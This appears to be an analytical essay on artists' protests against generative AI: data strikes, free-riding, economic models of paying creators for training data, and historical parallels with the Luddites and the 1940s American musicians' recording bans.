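Buyers gain from AI, as the growth in stock-image sales shows, and so do newcomers. Someone who can't draw can illustrate a board game they invented, and a tiny charity can have a poster. Some disabled people gain too. A painter whose hands now shake too much to hold a brush may be able to describe a picture and correct the result in stages. Comic-Con's art show excludes anything made even partially by AI, so it would reject that painter's picture along with one made from a single prompt.

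Supporters can reply that most of these benefits do not depend on unlicensed training, since a licensed generator could make the same poster. Most bans also apply to one site or event, so AI users can show their work elsewhere. And many disabled artists, including those in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, dislike generative AI themselves. These replies justify a convention in banning AI work, but they would not justify a law that kept generators from everyone. The convention could also easily make an exception for people who cannot make art without these tools.

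Large AI companies can afford licences that small developers and volunteers can't, and the fees may not reach artists. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that a major news company can threaten to sue if an AI firm won't pay, while a lone photographer has no such power. It also warns that large content owners can lobby for rules that favour them. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) examined 73 data deals and found only six that mentioned sharing revenue with contributors.

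Keeping techniques secret is the hardest response to defend as a protest. An illustrator who takes down her free tutorials wrongs nobody, since she never owed anyone lessons, but beginners lose far more than AI developers do. If AI has cut her income, she could reasonably charge for the lessons instead. That would help replace her lost earnings, and beginners who can pay could still learn.

### Objectors who earn nothing from art

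Lack of consent must explain part of the resistance, because displacement cannot explain all of it. Some of the angriest objectors are hobbyists with no income from art to lose, and the Unsplash photographers reacted to a training dataset before image generators could take anybody's customers.

Displacement helps explain when the protests began. Common Crawl had been copying web pages since 2008 without provoking mass protests by illustrators, which began only when the public could use image generators. Part of the reason is that few artists had known about the scraping. But a copy in an archive also did them no visible harm, whereas a generator could compete with them for commissions. Displacement also angers some hobbyists on working artists' behalf.

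The most plausible account is that the scraping gave artists a grievance and the competition made it urgent.

The anger is understandable, but it does not excuse everything people do because of it. An artist who withdraws her own work is giving up something of her own, and one who campaigns against a company that copied it is acting against those responsible. But someone who gets an innocent musician's songs deleted on a hunch, or blacklists a colleague for testing colours with AI, harms a person who had no part in the copying and often has no more power than the accuser.

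### What one artist can change

An artist who removed 500 pictures from LAION-5B's 5.85 billion would shrink the collection by one part in 11.7 million. The table shows how many artists would each have to remove 500 pictures to make a noticeable difference.

| Artists taking part | Pictures removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.0000085% |
| 10,000 | 5 million | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 500 million | 8.5% |
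| 3.5 million | 1.75 billion | 30% |

Most of the collection is not art, so it is fairer to the artist to compare their pictures with the art alone. Ren and colleagues estimated that the subset used to train one version of Stable Diffusion contained more than 191 million images of artwork. An artist's 500 pictures would still be only about one in 380,000 of those images.

Even a large withdrawal would do less damage than its size suggests, because each extra picture improves a model less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the number of training pictures cuts a model's errors by 10%. If a million artists withdrew 8.5% of the pictures, errors would rise by only about 1.4%. If half the pictures disappeared, errors would rise by about 11%. The developer could probably offset the 1.4% increase with a slightly better training method.

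Withholding pictures makes more difference to style mimicry, where they count as a share of the artist's own work rather than of everyone's. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many images of a person or an art style a model needs before it can imitate them on request. They counted how often hundreds of styles and famous faces appeared in the training data, then had three versions of Stable Diffusion produce 1,000 images of each. The resemblance jumped at between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the subject.

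An artist with 700 pictures online might therefore stop future models from imitating her when someone types her name if she removed 500 before the next scrape. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, including that every picture of a style teaches the model equally. Copies that fans have reposted would also count towards the total. Removing her pictures would not stop someone who had already saved 20 of them from using them to fine-tune a model.

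### Why a data strike needs numbers

In a *data strike*, a group withholds its work or other data to put pressure on AI developers. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, and concluded that they could be effective. But many people would have to take part. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* reports that about 30% of Netflix users, or 55 million people, would have to delete their data to wreck its recommendations.

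Illustrators would find it harder still. Netflix depends on what its own customers watch, whereas an AI company that lost one illustrator's pictures could use another's, or photographs, or the archive it copied years ago. Hutiri and colleagues note that resistance to scraping does reduce the supply of varied, high-quality material, which gives developers a reason to negotiate, though not an urgent one.

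*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares strikes with two other tactics. Poisoning, the tactic behind Nightshade, can let a small group do great harm, but if the company finds and deletes the bad data, the effect is the same as a strike. People can also give their data to a competitor they prefer. Since the first data a model gets are the most useful, about 20% of a system's users could help a rival reach around 80% of the best possible performance. For artists, this would mean supplying a generator that asks permission and pays, which would not appeal to those who want no generators at all. The paper also warns that strikes involving shared resources such as Wikipedia would probably do much more harm than good, because readers everywhere would suffer. Withdrawing free tutorials would similarly hurt the people who learn from them.

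The main obstacle to a strike is free-riding, or enjoying a benefit that other people paid for. Suppose a successful strike by 100,000 illustrators would be worth $1,000 a year to each of them, and joining costs $300 in lost commissions. If everyone joins and the strike succeeds, each is $700 better off. But an illustrator who stays out also gets the $1,000, and keeps the $300. Joining would pay her only if it raised the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points, which one person in 100,000 can't do, and if they all reason this way, nobody strikes.

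A company can also break a strike with small payments. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a site whose generator learns from members' work and competes with them for visitors. Members who share their work get a fraction of the generator's income. If nobody is sharing yet, a member gains by starting whenever the fraction on offer is larger than her own fraction of all the work on the site.

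In a hypothetical case, 20 equally good creators each earn $1,000 a month and all refuse to share their work. The site offers 6% of the generator's income, which is more than each creator's 5% share of the work. With the researchers' default value for how well the generator learns, and the quality of everyone's work held fixed, the first creator to accept earns $1,005. The others fall to $976 because the generator now takes some of their visitors, so each of them has a reason to accept too. Once all 20 accept, each earns $687, and anyone who pulls out alone drops to $678. The researchers compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off.

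An organisation that bargains for everyone could prevent this. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that people who sell information individually will always earn little, because copying costs almost nothing and competition pushes the price towards zero. They want trusted organisations to negotiate for large groups of creators, and competition authorities to confirm that this is legal. However, *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even publishers may have little bargaining power if AI companies can do without licences, and that workers needed decades of collective action to win their rights. A bargaining organisation would be much stronger if the law first gave its members the right to refuse.

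### When payment increases displacement

Many artists want developers to pay for training data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how these payments could leave creators richer while taking away their remaining customers.

The model describes a site like Shutterstock, which sells contributors' pictures and also offers a generator trained on them. One of the site's two creators makes better pictures than the other. Buyers have different tastes, so a creator's picture suits some of them better than others, while the generator can match any taste exactly. The site sets one price for all human-made pictures and another for AI pictures. Creators get a share of the sales of their own work and leave if their income does not cover the cost of staying. A creator who leaves takes her pictures out of the training data.

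If the site doesn't pay creators for training, it keeps all the money from AI pictures, so it would like to steer buyers towards them. But if the weaker creator sells too little, she will leave and the generator will get worse. Only this risk makes the site keep human-made pictures cheap enough for her to go on selling some.

Sharing AI revenue with contributors removes that protection. If AI pictures bring in 100 and the site shares 30% between the two contributors, each gets 15 even if neither sells any pictures of her own. At the same 30% rate, a creator would have to sell 50 worth of her own pictures to earn that much. The weaker creator now has a good reason to stay even if she loses her buyers, so the site can raise the price of human-made pictures and send those buyers to the generator.

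The table shows one of the researchers' numerical examples, with prices scaled to dollars and 1,000 possible buyers. Incomes are before the creators' own costs and rounded to the nearest $100.

| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a human-made picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | none on sale | $55 | $55 |
| Buyers of the better creator's work | 425 | 349 | 75 |
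| Buyers of the weaker creator's work | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Buyers of AI pictures | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Better creator's income | $3,500 | $3,700 | $9,000 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,000 | $500 | $7,600 |
| Site's income after paying creators | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |

Paying for training doesn't change the generator's quality or the price of its pictures, but it ends the weaker creator's sales and multiplies her income by about 15. The site earns less, so in this example it would pay only if the law required it. Buyers also lose, because human-made pictures cost more.

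The result is theoretical and depends on several assumptions. The most important is that the site loses a creator's pictures when she leaves. If it could keep them, her threat to leave would be weaker, and the site would have less reason to protect her sales even without payment. The researchers acknowledge this limit. They also assume that the site's generator can't make money without the site's own contributors. That assumption fits a stock-picture site better than Midjourney, whose developers collected pictures from across the web.

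The large incomes depend on having only two contributors. If 1,000 people shared the same 30, each would get 0.03. A real site would have more contributors and more AI sales, but payment keeps people there only if each person's share covers the cost of staying. In one extension of the model, the site pays creators according to how much their work improves the generator, and a creator who contributes little may not earn enough to stay. In another, the generator is harder to use, and if it is hard enough, the weaker creator gets some buyers back.

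The model also leaves out things that matter to many artists, because it assumes that buyers do not care whether a person made the picture and that creators care only about money. Someone who draws so that people will look at her drawings would not be happy to earn $7,600 by supplying data. An artist who wants both an income and an audience therefore has to ask for more than payment, as Hollywood's writers did when they bargained for limits on replacement.

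### When payment leads to better work

Keinan and Ben-Porat reach a more hopeful result about payment, although in their model a site can also easily break a boycott. They let creators choose how much effort to put into their work. They prove that, if all creators face the same costs, the total quality of human work rises as the site gives creators more of the generator's income. In their simulations, creators put in less effort when the generator is more powerful, but this effect disappears as the creators' share approaches 100%.

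The models differ because their sites make money in different ways. Luo's site can steer buyers to AI by raising the price of human-made pictures. Keinan and Ben-Porat's site has no prices, and visitors come for the human work. If that work gets worse, fewer people visit and the generator earns less too. Their assumption fits a site like YouTube or DeviantArt better, while Luo's fits a shop that sells stock pictures.

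Payment also rewards different things in the two models. In Luo's model, the quality of each creator's work is fixed, so payment only persuades creators to stay, and the researchers leave open whether it would keep people making new work. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's model, creators earn more by making something better. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, also finds that payment can encourage human work. Creators in that model can make something by hand at a cost or generate it for free. The generator produces too much work on some subjects and too little on others. Extra payments from the site can make it worthwhile to produce valuable work by hand, even if the site can't tell which work is AI-made.

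A fund that pays artists for pictures scraped ten years ago might be fair, but it gives nobody a reason to paint new ones. Campaigners who want human art to continue should care whether payment rewards new work.

### The Luddites

People who dismiss artists' objections often call them Luddites. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. The movement began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, who worked on frames that had existed for more than two centuries. They objected to how some employers used the frames, such as making cheap stockings by cutting up wide cloth and sewing it together, or hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. The knitters wanted an end to these practices and customary rates of pay, and they often spared the frames of employers who complied. In Yorkshire, by contrast, skilled cloth finishers attacked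 new machines that did their job.

They won little. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised their rates for a time. A bill to regulate the trade passed the House of Commons in 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of troops, and 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813.

The knitters' complaints about low pay, shoddy goods and untrained competitors resemble illustrators' complaints about AI. The knitters also had few lawful ways to organise because Parliament had banned trade unions, much as competition law now makes it risky for American freelancers to agree on fees. But the comparison leaves out artists' complaint that AI models were trained on their work without consent, since the knitting frames were not made from the knitters' work. Artists have also relied on petitions, lawsuits and deleting their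 accounts, whereas the knitters broke machines.

The Luddites were defeated, but they may have judged their own prospects correctly. Many hand workers in textiles grew poorer over the following decades, while later generations gained from cheap cloth. Resistance can be understandable from the people who lose, even if everyone else is eventually better off.

### The musicians' recording ban

On 1 August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records. According to *Sound Work* (2013), the union did this because radio stations and jukeboxes were using records in place of live players. An earlier Time report, *A.F.M.'s Ultimatum*, said that records, radio transcriptions and film soundtracks had left 11,000 musicians permanently unemployed. The union's president, James Petrillo, had already tried a ban in Chicago, which cost musicians there $125,000 in lost work.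 In 1942 he wanted record companies to pay royalties to the union.

The companies had seen the ban coming and recorded as much as they could in July. They then reissued old records, and one with vocals by the young Frank Sinatra became far more popular than it had been the first time. They also recorded singers with vocal groups instead of bands. But their stock of unreleased music ran out. Decca settled in September 1943 and agreed to pay into a relief fund that the union controlled. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944, more than a year after their rivals had started making new records. The union had refused President Roosevelt's request to give in.

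A second ban lasted for most of 1948. NAEB (1948), a newsletter for educational broadcasters, reported that it ended with a five-year contract and a $2 million trust fund, financed by record royalties, that would hire jobless musicians to give free public concerts. The musicians had won something like the payments in Luo's model. Records now gave some of them an income but continued to replace them. Annual record sales in the United States had risen from 127 million in 1941 to 400 million in 1947.

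The bans also had harmful effects the union did not intend. Singers could record during the first ban but instrumentalists could not, which helped push the big bands out of fashion, although wartime conscription and petrol rationing hurt them too. The early development of bebop, a new style of jazz, went largely unrecorded, so people outside a few clubs could not hear or learn from it. The union's wider restrictions on broadcasting also angered the public. Talbott's *A Study of Some of the Policies and Practices* describes how Congress passed the Lea Act against these restrictions in 1946. By 1948 the union had dropped nearly all its rules affecting radio programmes.

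This case resembles the present more closely than the Luddites' does, because the companies were replacing musicians with recordings of musicians' own playing. But Petrillo had advantages that illustrators lack. His union had near-total membership. At a hearing reported by NAB (1948), the radio stations' trade association, a witness said the union had a monopoly of the country's competent musicians. Members who broke the ban risked their careers, which largely prevented free-riding. Illustrators have no such union, and an AI company can use pictures from anywhere in the world.

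The other advantage was that record companies needed new performances. Reissues could satisfy listeners only for a while, so the companies lost more with every month of the ban. An AI company can wait much longer, because a generator can keep making new pictures from old ones. Film and television actors are the performers who most resemble Petrillo's members today. Their union covers most of the people a studio wants to hire, and a studio still needs them on camera.
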